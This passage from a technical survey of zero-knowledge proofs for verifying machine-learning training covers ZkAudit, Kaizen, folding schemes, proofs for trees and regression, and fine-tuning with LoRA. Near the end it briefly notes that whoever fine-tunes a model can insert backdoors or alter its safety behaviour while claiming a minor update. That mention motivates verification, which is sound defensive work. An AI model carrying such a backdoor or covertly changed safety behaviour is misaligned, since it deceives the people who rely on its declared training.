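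The experiments measured speed rather than accuracy. No value overflowed, but that does not show how well the fixed-point network learned.

### ZkAudit: training in a general-purpose system

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, who did measure accuracy, used the general-purpose proof system halo2 for the training stage of ZkAudit instead of designing a protocol for neural networks. In halo2, the prover lays out the computation in a grid of field elements. Rules can require two cells to be equal, the cells in a row to satisfy a polynomial equation, or some cells in a row to appear together in a lookup table. A training step becomes a long list of such rows. Much of the forward pass carries over to the backward pass. For example, the backward pass of a convolution, which slides a small set of weights across an image, is also a convolution.

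They tested MobileNet v2, an image classifier small enough for phones, and a film recommender. A training step on a single image took 47.5 seconds to prove at a scale of 4,096 and 328.3 seconds at 32,768. Proving time nearly doubled with each extra bit of precision, because the lookup tables doubled in size. The proofs were about 9 kilobytes and took 10 milliseconds to check. A training step for the recommender took 3 to 24 seconds to prove.

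For the image tasks, they fine-tuned classifiers on three datasets and compared the results with ordinary 32-bit floating-point training:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Fixed-point accuracy | Floating-point accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin diseases | 23 | 15,557 | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Flowers | 102 | 1,020 | 79.7% | 80.4% |
| Cars | 196 | 8,144 | 49.8% | 50.4% |

The recommender, trained on about 900,000 film ratings, matched floating-point training at a scale of 8,192. So for models of this size, fixed-point arithmetic reduces accuracy by less than one percentage point if the scale is large enough.

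The cheapest run that stayed within 1% of floating-point accuracy would cost $282 to prove, or about 219 hours on one rented machine at $1.286 an hour. An audit that required training the recommender twice would cost $8,456. The researchers carried out the training runs but estimated the proving costs from the time that individual proofs take.

ZkAudit and zkDL used different hardware and networks, so their proving times are not directly comparable. The two systems do illustrate a trade-off between proving time and verification time. zkDL's matrix-based protocol keeps the prover fast, but its verifier still needs at least 190 milliseconds per step. A halo2 verifier needs about 10 milliseconds per proof, while the prover may take minutes on a single image.

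### Larger and less regular networks

In *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (2025), Cong, Chow and colleagues aim for both a fast prover and a short proof. They describe a network as a graph whose nodes are matrix operations. The prover starts with a claim about the final output and reduces it, node by node, to claims about the inputs and weights. It then proves that it carried out this reduction correctly, and the verifier sees only this second proof. For M operations on n × n matrices, the prover's work grows with M · n², while the proof size and checking time grow only with the logarithm of M · n. The second proof also hides the graph, so the developer can keep the architecture secret, which ZkAudit does not allow.

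The benchmark published with *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* covers a forward pass, not training. It runs a single input vector through a network with 1,024 layers and about 1.07 billion weights. On a 64-core server, the computation took 3.53 seconds without a proof and 2,091 seconds with one, about 590 times as long. The proof was 99 kilobytes and took 173 milliseconds to check. Moving from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers added only 6% to the proving time. The backward pass of a simple network consists of the same kinds of matrix operations, so the framework could in principle cover training. However, the computation graph would be larger, and the prover would need a new proof for every training step.

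Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, reuse the same weights at every position. The gradient for a weight is therefore a sum over all positions, and the proof has to show that the computation at each position starts from the state computed at the previous one. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves this form of backpropagation with sumcheck.

Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, need more lookups. Their attention layers apply softmax to a score for every pair of tokens, the pieces of words that the model reads, and the scores cover too wide a range for one table. Liao and colleagues, who prove the training of small add-ons to such models, split each exponent into digits. To look up exp(−37), the prover can multiply exp(−30) by exp(−7), so two tables of ten entries replace one of a hundred. Their system uses five digits, each with a table of 65,536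 entries. Many transformers also replace ReLU with a smooth function, SwiGLU. Its derivative takes many values besides 0 and 1, so a sign bit is not enough. The prover instead uses one table for the function and another for its derivative.

The equations also become harder to get right. Liao and colleagues' formula for passing the error back through a transformer block has no term for the shortcut that adds the block's input directly to its output. The formula also multiplies by the learned scale of the normalization step but ignores how the mean and variance change with the input. Even with sound cryptography, a proof of that formula would certify gradients that differ from those of standard training software.

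Liang and colleagues avoid these gradients by proving only the forward pass, using sumcheck for the matrix products and lookups for the exponentials and inverse square roots.

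## Proving every step: joining thousands of step proofs into one

A lender that proves 10,000 training steps separately leaves the regulator with 10,000 proofs to check. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proof of a single step is 220 kilobytes, so 10,000 would take up 2.2 gigabytes.

If the lender instead proved the whole run as one set of equations, the prover would have to hold the witness for every step in memory at once. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), a design for federated learning, ran into this limit with a small recurrent network, which applies the same operation at each position of a sequence. A single circuit for more than 32 positions needed more memory than was practical. One training step of a deep network is a far larger computation than one of those positions.

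Incrementally verifiable computation avoids both problems. After step i, the prover holds one short proof of this statement:

The weights in commitment cᵢ follow from the weights in commitment c₀ by i correct training steps on the data in commitment c_D.

To continue, the prover runs step i + 1, makes a proof of the same statement with i + 1 in place of i, and deletes the old proof. Each new proof shows that the current step is correct and that the proof for the previous step is valid. The regulator therefore checks only the last proof, because if it is valid, so was the one before it, and so on back to c₀. In *Mira*, Beal and Fisch trace the method to 2008.

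Each statement must include the step number because it determines the mini-batch and learning rate. Without it, the lender could skip an inconvenient mini-batch or use a favourable one twice. Every statement also includes the same c₀ and c_D, so the lender cannot switch to different starting weights or data halfway through.

### Checking a proof inside another proof

The most direct way to do this is recursion. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can write the check as equations and add them to the equations for the next training step. For step 5, the private inputs are the weights before and after the step, the mini-batch, and the proof for step 4. The equations require that the new weights are what the training step produces, that the two sets of weights match c₄ and c₅, and that the proof for step 4 passes every check the regulator would have made.

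This only works with succinct proofs. If checking a proof took as many equations as the computation it covers, each step's circuit would need equations for that step plus the equivalent of all earlier steps, so the circuit would grow throughout the run.

Even a short check can need many equations. Many commitments are points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with its own rule for adding two of them. The coordinates of these points usually belong to a different finite field from the one the circuit uses, so to multiply two coordinates, the prover has to split them into small pieces and prove that each piece is in range. Many short proofs also rely on pairings, operations on pairs of curve points that take many such multiplications. In a non-interactive sumcheck, every challenge is a hash of the earlier messages. The circuit has to recompute each hash, and an ordinary hash function needs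 tens of thousands of equations per call. Beal and Fisch call this extra work the recursive overhead and describe it as substantial in the traditional constructions.

### Folding two claims into one

With folding, the prover merges the old claim with the new one at each step instead of checking the old one. The merged claim is true only if both were, so the prover can leave the check until the end of the run.

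Nova, a folding scheme from 2022, works on equations that contain one multiplication. Take a · b = c, and suppose that step 1 gives 3 · 4 = 12 and step 2 gives 2 · 5 = 10. The prover merges them by adding r times the second set of numbers to the first, where r is a random challenge. With r = 7:

a = 3 + 7 · 2 = 17

b = 4 + 7 · 5 = 39

c = 12 + 7 · 10 = 82

But 17 · 39 is 663, not 82, so the merged numbers no longer satisfy the equation. Nova gets round this with a looser equation that has two extra values:

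a · b = u · c + e

An ordinary claim has u = 1 and e = 0. The prover merges u like the other values, which gives 1 + 7 · 1 = 8. Now u · c is 656, which falls short of 663 by 7, and e has to make up the difference. The gap arises because multiplying two sums also multiplies numbers from step 1 with numbers from step 2. These mixed products form the cross term:

T = a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ − u₁c₂ − u₂c₁ = 15 + 8 − 10 − 12 = 1

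The rule for the new e is e₁ + r · T + r² · e₂, which here is 0 + 7 · 1 + 0 = 7, as needed.

The prover has to commit to T before it learns r. Suppose the prover falsely claimed in step 2 that 2 · 5 = 11. The merged c is then 89 and u · c is 712, so e would have to be −49. The rule gives −49 only if T is −7, which the prover would have had to choose before knowing that r would be 7. In a field of realistic size, it has a negligible chance of guessing right.

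In a real training step, a, b and c are lists of millions of numbers, and the verifier sees only commitments to them. Folding still works because the commitment to a₁ plus r times the commitment to a₂ is a commitment to a₁ + r · a₂. The circuit for the next step only needs to check that the prover combined the commitments correctly. *KZH-Fold* reports that this check takes two operations on curve points in Nova, while in Halo, an earlier scheme, the number of operations grows with the logarithm of the size of the step.

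Beal and Fisch point out that equations with more multiplications produce more cross terms. Multiplying three merged values instead of two gives two cross terms, and the prover has to compute and commit to both. Designers of folding schemes therefore try to keep the equations simple.

Another difficulty with using Nova for training is that the merged claim is as long as the witness for a whole step, and the final check takes time proportional to that length. For a network with 10 million weights, the weights alone take up 320 megabytes at 32 bytes per field element, and the activations and gradients add more. The prover can compress the last merged claim into a short proof. According to Kadianakis and colleagues, this takes 24 times as much prover work as a folding step, and nobody can extend the compressed proof afterwards. A lender that might resume training would therefore have to keep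 the uncompressed claim.

Kadianakis and colleagues built a scheme whose merged claim grows only with the square root of the step's size. In a test on 2,000 hashes, it sent about 2,000 times less data than Nova but took three times as long to prove.

### Merging claims about commitments

Provers can also merge claims about polynomial commitments, a technique called accumulation. A sumcheck ends with a claim that a committed polynomial has a certain value at a random point, and checking this claim is often the hardest part to fit into a circuit.

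The polynomial f(x,y) = 3 + x + 2y + 3xy from the earlier sumcheck example has the value 40 at the point (10, 4), modulo 101. Let a second committed polynomial be g(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y, which has the value 25 there. With a random challenge of 2, the prover merges them into

f + 2g = 5 + 5x + 4y + 3xy

At (10, 4) this is 191, or 90 modulo 101, which matches 40 + 2 · 25. The verifier can combine the two commitments in the same way, so one opening replaces two. If the prover had claimed that g(10, 4) was 26, the merged claim would be 92, and the opening would fail. A false claim about f could cancel this error, but only for one value of the challenge.

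Claims from different training steps usually concern different points, so the prover must run another sumcheck to bring them to a common point before merging them as above.

### Kaizen

Kaizen, the system presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, combines recursion with this kind of merging. It has three parts.

The prover makes a GKR-style proof for each training step, using a protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. GKR treats a computation as a stack of layers of additions and multiplications. For example, in (a + b) · (c + d), the bottom layer holds the four inputs, the middle layer the two sums and the top layer their product. The verifier starts with a claim about the top layer. A sumcheck turns it into a claim about the middle layer at a random point, and a second sumcheck turns that into a claim about the inputs. In Kaizen, the computation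 is one step of gradient descent, so the inputs include the old weights and the mini-batch, and the output is the new weights.

The advantage of GKR for training is that the prover doesn't have to commit to intermediate values, whereas zkDL commits to the values on both sides of every ReLU. Tsutsumi notes in *GKRFold*, a forum post about compressing GKR proofs, that the prover's time is proportional to the size of the computation. The drawback is that GKR proofs get larger and take longer to check as the number of layers grows.

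Recursion removes this drawback for the regulator. Each step's proof also certifies that the previous step's proof passed its checks, so the regulator never sees the earlier proofs.

The third part reduces the recursive overhead. Each step's proof ends with claims about committed polynomials, such as the old and new weights. Checking an opening for each claim inside the next circuit would take a lot of computation. Kaizen uses polynomial commitments that can be aggregated, so the prover merges the new claims with those carried over from earlier steps, and the circuit checks only that the merging was done correctly.

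Suppose the lender has finished step 500 and holds the commitment c₅₀₀ with its proof. It trains on the next mini-batch, commits to the new weights as c₅₀₁, and makes a GKR-style proof of the update. It then merges the opening claims and proves that it merged them correctly and that the proof for step 500 was valid. If the lender is happy with the model, it sends c₅₀₁ and the new proof to the regulator. Otherwise it repeats the procedure for step 502.

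The benchmark uses VGG-11, an image classifier, with 10 million parameters and mini-batches of 16. The published figures differ between the preprint of February 2024 and the version that appeared at a conference later that year, whose figures Liang and colleagues list in a comparison of systems:

| | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Proving one step | 22 minutes | 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) |
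| Proof size | 1.36 MB | 1.63 MB |
| Checking time | 103 ms | 130 ms |

Liang and colleagues list another 218 seconds for commitments in the conference version, which would bring the total to about 18 minutes. Proving became faster between the two versions, but the proof became larger and slower to check.

The preprint also reports that Kaizen is 43 times as fast as generic recursion and needs at least 224 times less additional memory. Applied to the preprint's time of 22 minutes per step, the speed-up implies that generic recursion would take about 16 hours per step. The comparisons below also use the preprint's figures.

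*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that the results cover one training step on a simplified, smaller version of VGG-11. One step is enough to measure the regulator's work, because the proof size and checking time don't depend on the number of steps. It is less informative about the prover's work, because the prover would have to keep up this pace for the whole run.

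### SUMMER: recurrent networks

Recurrent networks contain a second chain inside each training step. Take a very simple one that reads three numbers and updates a hidden state h after each:

h_t = w · h_{t−1} + x_t

With w = 0.5, inputs of 2, 1 and 1, and a starting state of 0, the states are 2, 2 and 2. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared difference, the error at the last position is 1. Passing it back multiplies it by w each time, so the errors at the three positions are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Each position contributes its error times the state before it, and the gradient for w is the sum:

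0.25 · 0 + 0.5 · 2 + 1 · 2 = 3

This is backpropagation through time. The proof has to cover every term of the sum, so that the prover cannot leave a position out.

Real recurrent networks also apply non-linear functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that keeps the state between −1 and 1. SUMMER, the system by Li and Fan, checks these functions with LogUp, the lookup argument based on sums of fractions. It then joins the commitments and proofs from successive training steps using Merkle trees.

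A Merkle root alone does not show whether the proofs under it are valid, so SUMMER also composes the sumcheck and lookup proofs recursively. This produces one commitment and one proof, whose size and checking time do not depend on the number of steps.

Li and Fan tested SUMMER on a network with 12 million parameters that models text one character at a time. Proving each training step took 70.1 seconds. This was 8.5 times as fast as their baseline for incrementally verifiable computation and used 11.6 times less memory. The proof was 165 kilobytes and took 20 milliseconds to check.

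That is about a nineteenth of Kaizen's 22 minutes, for a slightly larger network, but parameter count is a poor guide to the work in a training step. VGG-11 is a convolutional network, so it reuses its weights across the image. On a 32 × 32 pixel image, a layer that keeps the image's size uses each weight about 1,000 times. A recurrent network uses each weight once per position in the text, so its work depends on the text's length.

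### Other ways to join the proofs

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* joins its proofs in two stages. The prover first combines the proofs for each block of 10,000 steps into one proof of 2.6 megabytes, about 850 times smaller than the separate proofs together. It then combines the block proofs into a final proof of 4.1 megabytes for the whole run. Using folding instead of recursion gives a final proof of 5.7 megabytes. Each step takes an average of 16.8 seconds to prove at the smaller of two settings, so 10,000 steps would take one prover about 47 hours.

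*ZK-HybridFL* used Nova to get past its limit of 32 positions. The folded proof was 1.4 kilobytes and took 7.9 milliseconds to check. Proving took 59 seconds for 64 positions and about 210 seconds for 256, so the time rose almost in proportion to sequence length. This test covered only predictions, but training also repeats one operation many times.

Folding one step after another also means that the last proof has to wait for all the others. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) changed the folding method from *Mira* so that the prover can merge two claims that each came from earlier merges. Several processors can then fold different parts at the same time and combine the results in pairs, which made proving up to six times as fast. *ZKTorch* also proves only predictions.

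A similar arrangement could shorten the wait for a proof of training. The training steps have to run in order, but the lender can save the weights and the optimizer's state every 100 steps and have a different machine prove each stretch. One machine would prove that steps 501 to 600 lead from c₅₀₀ to c₆₀₀, another would prove the next 100 steps, and a merged proof would cover all 200. Beal and Fisch describe the general form of this technique, called proof-carrying data, in which the steps form a branching graph instead of a single chain. Together, the machines would do at least as much work as a single prover.

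Tsutsumi has proposed folding GKR proofs directly. In his version, each layer of a GKR proof needs six sumchecks, so 1,000 training steps of a 50-layer network would need 300,000. His method would fold them into one, similar to zkDL's stacking. He calls the idea early-stage and warns that the mathematics may not be fully rigorous. One reader asked how the method would handle layers of different sizes, which would matter for a network such as VGG-11.

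### Why Kaizen and zkDL are hard to compare

Kaizen takes 22 minutes to prove a training step, and zkDL takes less than a second per step when it proves 16 or more steps together. Both figures are for networks with about 10 million weights, but this doesn't necessarily mean that zkDL is more than a thousand times as fast.

Part of the gap exists because zkDL's benchmark network is fully connected, so it uses each weight only once per image in the forward pass, while VGG-11's convolutional layers reuse each weight many times. zkDL's larger mini-batches, of 64 images instead of 16, offset some of this difference.

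Hardware can affect proving time as much as the protocol does. zkDL's prover is written for graphics processors and ran on an A100. On the same type of card, Liang and colleagues found that their own prover slowed by a factor of up to 70 when other users were sharing the machine, so even two runs of the same program are comparable only under controlled conditions.

Kaizen's proving time also includes proving that the previous proof was valid, which zkDL never does. In exchange, Kaizen's verifier has much less to do. After 32 training steps, proved in two blocks of 16, zkDL's verifier has received about 2 megabytes of proofs and commitments and taken 27 seconds to check them. Kaizen's verifier receives 1.36 megabytes and takes a tenth of a second, and it would need no more than that after 32,000 steps. But proving 32 steps takes Kaizen almost 12 hours, compared with about 27 seconds for zkDL.

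A regulator who checks one short run might well prefer zkDL. A small proof is far more useful when the run is long or when thousands of customers each want to check the same model, because the lender makes the proof once and everyone who checks it saves time.

### What still grows with the run

Recursion and folding keep the proof short and let the prover work on one step at a time, but the prover still has to prove every step. At Kaizen's speed, a hundred steps take about 37 hours and a thousand take ten times as long. Tan and colleagues treat this as inherent in proving the whole training process. This is one reason they instead prove a property of the finished model, using a statement whose size does not depend on the number of steps. They consider it more urgent that a prover can influence the training, for example by choosing the randomness.

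Long chains also weaken the mathematical case for security. To show that the lender knew a valid witness for all 10,000 steps, a security proof has to work backward from the last proof to the first, extracting each proof from the one after it. In the standard argument, each extraction can multiply the extractor's running time, so the argument formally covers only short chains. Nobody has turned this gap into a practical attack, and designers generally assume that long chains are secure too.

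Hash functions cause a related problem. Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transformation usually treat the hash as a perfectly random function. Beal and Fisch describe replacing that function with a real hash function as a heuristic, meaning that it is supported by experience rather than proof. Most non-interactive proofs depend on this heuristic, but recursion depends on it more heavily because the circuit must contain the hash function, and a perfectly random function cannot be written as a short list of equations.

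## Proving every step for regression and tree models

Kaizen takes minutes to prove a single training step of a small image classifier, but many models that a regulator might want to check are far simpler. Melissaris and colleagues, two of whom work at J.P. Morgan, chose XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. It routinely predicts better than deep networks on medium-sized tables of data, such as loan records, and finance and healthcare firms use it widely. Logistic regression also remains useful, even alongside large models, because a developer can run its records through a large pre-trained model and train only a small classifier on the output.

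Proving training was difficult even for the simple models that researchers tried first. Garg and colleagues report that an earlier proof system for linear regression ran out of memory beyond 2,000 records on a machine with 64 gigabytes of RAM.

### Rounding with imaginary parties

Garg and colleagues use succinct proofs for additions and multiplications. They use a technique called MPC-in-the-head for rounding and comparisons, because these operations take many field equations.

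In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several parties compute with a secret that none of them knows. To share the number 5,200, a dealer can pick a random line that equals 5,200 at x = 0, such as 5,200 + 31x, and give party 1 the value 5,231 and party 2 the value 5,262. In a finite field, one share reveals nothing about the secret, but two shares determine the line and therefore the secret. The parties can add two secrets by each adding their own shares of them.

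In MPC-in-the-head, the prover simulates all the parties in a multi-party computation. It commits to a record of everything each party saw, and the verifier picks a random subset of the records to open. If the prover cheated, some of the records contradict each other, and the verifier will almost certainly find a contradiction. The opened records are too few to reconstruct the secrets.

Suppose the parties hold shares of 5,200 and want to divide it by 256. They also hold shares of a random mask, 37 × 256 + 100 = 9,572, and of its low part, 100. They reveal only the masked sum, 14,772, which leaves a remainder of 180 when divided by 256. They can then use their shares to compute

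(5,200 + 100 − 180) / 256 = 20

If the low part of the mask were 200, the result would be 21. Over all possible masks, the result is 21 in 80 cases out of 256 and 20 in the rest, so the rounding is random but correct on average. This helps with small gradients. In the earlier one-weight example, a gradient of 4 gave an update of 104, which always rounded to zero. With random masks, the same update moves the weight in 104 cases out of 256.

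However, the prover chooses the masks, and the proof shows only that they lie in the right range. A dishonest prover could pick masks that push each rounding in the direction it prefers. The masks are therefore part of the training randomness, and the verifier needs some assurance about how they were chosen.

Comparisons work the same way, except that the parties keep only the top bit. Garg and colleagues also replace the S-shaped function of logistic regression with straight lines that give 0 for scores below −0.5, 1 for scores above 0.5, and the score plus 0.5 in between. A score of 0.3 then gives a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.57. They cite earlier work that found little loss of accuracy from such changes.

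### Shortening the proof

On its own, MPC-in-the-head produces a proof at least as long as the computation, partly because the opened parties hold shares of the whole dataset. In Garg and colleagues' protocol, the prover commits to those shares instead of revealing them, then uses sumcheck to prove that each opened party multiplied and added correctly. Each share also packs 64 secrets into one number, which shortens the messages between parties. The commitments use hash functions instead of elliptic curves, and Garg and colleagues attribute most of the protocol's speed to this choice.

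The design also allows streaming, where the prover loads data from disk as needed. It can split long polynomials into pieces that fit in memory, so a longer run doesn't need a larger machine, though this makes the proof slightly longer. The prototype does not yet implement streaming, and the tests used a machine with 512 gigabytes of memory.

### What the regression proof costs

The largest test used 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes of data. With mini-batches of 1,024 records, this makes 256 training steps, or one pass over the data.

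| Phase | Proving | Checking | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline: preparing masks and other random values | Not timed | Not timed | Under 140 MB (estimate) |
| Data checks | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Online: the training itself | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |

The whole proof is under 350 megabytes. Ordinary training took about 1 second, and training in the 128-bit field took about 11.5 seconds, even without rounding or the activation function. The online phase took about 518 times as long as ordinary training and 45 times as long as training in the field. Adding the data checks raises these figures to about 4,200 and 366. The full overhead is higher because these figures exclude the offline phase, which Garg and colleagues did not implement. A lender could run that phase before the data arrives.

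The data checks take seven times as long as the online phase because of the packing. The forward pass and the gradient need the records packed differently, so the prover has to show that both versions contain the same data. zkDL uses one commitment for both a matrix and its transpose. The lender can reuse the data checks when it trains another model on the same records.

Checking the proof takes about 26 seconds, while retraining the model takes one second. For a model this small, the proof doesn't save the regulator any work, but it is useful because it keeps the records and weights private.

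The test used 512 imaginary parties. By Garg and colleagues' formula, a cheating prover would have about a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of escaping detection in that part of the protocol. That is ample protection when a verifier picks the parties in real time, but it leaves less of a safety margin in a non-interactive proof, where the prover can retry in private.

Sharma instead adapted a sumcheck method designed for deep networks to regression. On credit-card default records with 23 features and mini-batches of up to 256, each step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check, and produced an 80-kilobyte proof. The proof grows in proportion to the number of features, so with 1,024 features it would reach about 3.6 megabytes per step, compared with about 0.77 megabytes for the online proof of Garg and colleagues. Sharma's method is therefore better suited to tables with few features, although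 it makes the trained weights public.

### Why trees need other methods

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a borrower's income is below 30,000. The borrower goes left or right after each test until they reach a leaf, which holds a prediction. To train a tree, the program scores every possible test on the records at a node, splits the records using the best one, and repeats this for both groups.

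Most of this work is comparing numbers and moving records, with no large matrix products for sumcheck to compress. A circuit's operations must also be fixed in advance, but each record's path depends on secret data. A proof that re-ran the construction would need a lot of computation to sort the records without revealing the groups.

*Sparrow* (Pappas and Papadopoulos, 2024) avoids this by checking the finished tree from the leaves up. The prover sends every record down to its leaf and counts the outcomes there for each value of each feature. Adding the counts of two sibling nodes gives the counts of their parent, and so on up to the root. The prover then shows that every split in the tree was the best available.

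Suppose a lender has eight borrowers in three income bands and claims that the best tree splits them after band 1:

| Income band | Leaf | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | Right | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Right | 0 | 2 |

The two leaves together give the root's counts for each band, which are enough to score any split. The score is the Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from the same group have different outcomes. Splitting after band 1 gives two groups with impurities of 0.375 each. Splitting after band 2 gives groups with impurities of 0.444 and 0, or 0.333 on average over the eight borrowers. A lower score is better, so the lender's tree fails the check.

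The lender cannot cheat by sending records to the wrong leaves, because it must also prove that each record followed the tree's questions. Every record passes through the root, so the root's counts are the same for any tree. If the root's split is correct, its children receive the correct records, and the same argument applies at each level below. The check takes one pass over the data, while training takes one pass for each level of the tree.

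Sparrow also reduces memory use. Every record goes through the same checks, so the prover can recompute a record's intermediate values as needed instead of storing them all. For a single tree trained on about a million artificial records with 16 features, the prover used 0.42 gigabytes, compared with 90 gigabytes for a similar system that kept everything in memory. The two systems had almost the same proving times.

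### XGBoost

XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. For a record with predicted probability p and true outcome y, it computes the gradient g = p − y and the second derivative h = p(1 − p). G and H are the sums of these over a group of records. Splitting the group into a left part L and a right part R then scores

gain = ½ · [G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − G²/(H + λ)] − γ

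The settings λ and γ discourage extreme predictions and needless splits. If the eight borrowers all start with a predicted probability of 0.5, and λ is 1 and γ is 0, splitting after band 1 gives a gain of 0.5 and splitting after band 2 gives 0.533, so the second split is again better. Its left leaf gets the value G/(H + λ) = −1/2.5 = −0.4. With a learning rate of 0.3, subtracting 0.3 × −0.4 raises the scores of the borrowers in that leaf from 0 to 0.12, which makes default slightly more likely.

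In ZKBoost, Melissaris and colleagues extended the idea of checking finished trees to this sequence. The finished model contains all the trees, so the prover can first compute every record's score after each tree, then check each tree against the scores that the earlier trees produced. XGBoost has to build the trees one after another, but separate processors could prove them at the same time.

Ordinary XGBoost uses floating-point numbers, and its results can vary between computers. Melissaris and colleagues therefore wrote a deterministic fixed-point version, which also prevents a dishonest lender from choosing among random seeds. It replaces the S-shaped function with a line that rises from 0 at a score of −2 to 1 at a score of 2. For the score of 0.12, both give a probability of 0.53, but at a score of 2 the line gives 1 and the S-shaped function gives 0.88. The fixed-point version also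 sorts each feature into bins of equal width, and it lacks some of the standard program's capabilities, such as its special handling of missing values.

With 100 trees of depth 5, the results were:

| Dataset | Fixed-point accuracy | XGBoost accuracy | Proving, fast network | Proving, slow network | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.1% | 98.0% | 19 min | 32 min | 52 GB |
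| Credit-card default | 81.9% | 81.7% | 22 min | 38 min | 61 GB |
| Forest cover | 86.4% | 86.1% | 53 min | 93 min | 154 GB |

The fixed-point version of XGBoost scored within one percentage point of the ordinary version in all the binary classification tests. On the credit data, the ordinary version trained in 0.22 seconds and the fixed-point version in 6.83 seconds. If the machines were comparable, proving took about 6,000 times as long as ordinary training and 190 times as long as fixed-point training.

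The number of records has little effect on proving time. The credit dataset has more than 50 times as many records as the breast cancer dataset, but proving took only 17% longer. The number of possible splits has a larger effect. With 54 features, 128 bins per feature and 31 splits per tree, the prover has to score about 21 million candidates for the forest cover model, and each score involves divisions that each require several comparisons.

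To add up the gradients in each bin, ZKBoost uses a weighted form of the lookup argument. If three records in bins 1, 1 and 2 have gradients of −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the prover shows that

−0.5/(β+1) + 0.5/(β+1) − 0.5/(β+2) = 0/(β+1) − 0.5/(β+2)

This was three to four times as fast as the memory-checking approach that Sparrow uses.

ZKBoost needed a new safeguard for comparing numbers. It reads a number's sign from its top bit, but zero has two binary representations in a field whose prime is one less than a power of two. With p = 7, for example, 7 equals 0, so zero can be written as 000 or as 111, whose top bit marks it as negative. A dishonest prover could use this to claim that one of two equal numbers is smaller. ZKBoost therefore makes the prover show that the top bit is 0 whenever the number is zero.

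### A proof for one verifier

ZKBoost's speed depends on a form of commitment that works only with a particular verifier. Suppose the verifier holds two secret numbers, 7 and 20. The prover commits to the value 5 by holding a tag equal to 20 + 5 × 7 = 55, which it gets from a preparatory protocol that doesn't reveal the verifier's numbers. To change the value to 6, the prover would need the tag 62, which it can't work out without knowing the 7 and, in a large field, has almost no chance of guessing.

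Anyone who knows the verifier's numbers can forge tags, so nobody else can rely on a transcript of the proof. If a court or a rejected applicant wanted to check the lender's credit model, the lender would have to repeat the whole 61-gigabyte exchange with them. Sparrow produces a proof that anyone can check, but proving takes longer. Melissaris and colleagues compared the two approaches on a random forest, which trains each tree independently on a random sample of the records. With 262,144 records and 64 trees, Sparrow took 155 minutes, not counting the proof of the random sampling, and their own method took 26 minutes on a fast network and 53 on a slow one. Their tree checks would also work with a publicly verifiable proof system, but proving would take longer.

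### What carries over to deep networks

Proofs for deep networks can use the same methods for comparison, division and handling overflow, since these do not depend on the model. Sparrow's memory-saving method suits any computation that repeats one small circuit many times, such as running a batch of records through the same network.

Garg and colleagues see no fundamental barrier to extending their protocol to convolutional networks, but the size of its proofs would be a problem. In their measurements, each additional weight adds about 160 bytes to the proof of every step. At that rate, one layer of 1,024 × 1,024 weights would add nearly 170 megabytes per step.

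A proof of training for boosted trees needs to check only the finished model, because that model keeps every tree built during training. A deep network overwrites its weights at each step, so the prover has to supply the intermediate weights to show how it reached the final ones. Logistic regression can also be checked from the finished model, because its loss is convex and a proof can check how close the final weights are to the best possible ones.

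## Proving only the fine-tuning

A proof that follows training step by step is shorter if it starts later in the run, because it has fewer steps to cover. Suppose the lender also wants a language model that summarises loan applications for its staff. It downloads an open model, called the base model, and fine-tunes it by training it a little longer on the lender's own examples. The lender then proves only the fine-tuning steps.

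Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining. The larger dataset in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* has 200,000 examples of up to 2,048 tokens each, or at most 410 million tokens. Llama 2, a family of open models, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, almost 5,000 times as many.

This short stage can still change the behaviour that a regulator cares about. Shang and Chen (2026) warn in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* that whoever does the fine-tuning can insert backdoors, alter safety behaviour or overwrite large parts of a model while claiming to have made a small update. Xia and colleagues add that a company selling fine-tuning may skip some of the customer's data or use different settings from the ones it declared. They call fine-tuning the natural place to start with proofs, because a prover can commit to the base model once and reuse the commitment at every step.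 Reusing the commitment works only if the fine-tuning leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does exactly that. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + B · A

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096. Together they are called an adapter, and they have 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as the full matrix.

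Let X hold the layer's inputs and E the error at its output. The gradients are

G = Xᵀ · E (gradient for W′)

G_B = G · Aᵀ

G_A = Bᵀ · G

For example, a 2 × 2 matrix W might have a rank-1 adapter in which B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (3, 4). If G has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), then G_B is (11, 4) and G_A is (1, 4). With a learning rate of 0.1, B becomes (−0.1, 1.6) and A becomes (2.9, 3.6), while W does not change. The prover has to prove both gradients and both updates.

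### Why the saving is smaller than it looks

Freezing W removes only the weight gradient, one of the three large matrix products in a layer's training step, so training 1/256 of the weights does not reduce the proving work by a factor of 256. The model still needs W to make predictions, and the error still has to pass back through W to reach the adapters in earlier layers.

LoRA saves about a third of the matrix arithmetic. For each frozen matrix, the prover also avoids range checks on 16.8 million gradient entries and doesn't have to track Adam's running averages. But it still has to prove the activations, softmaxes and other non-linear functions.

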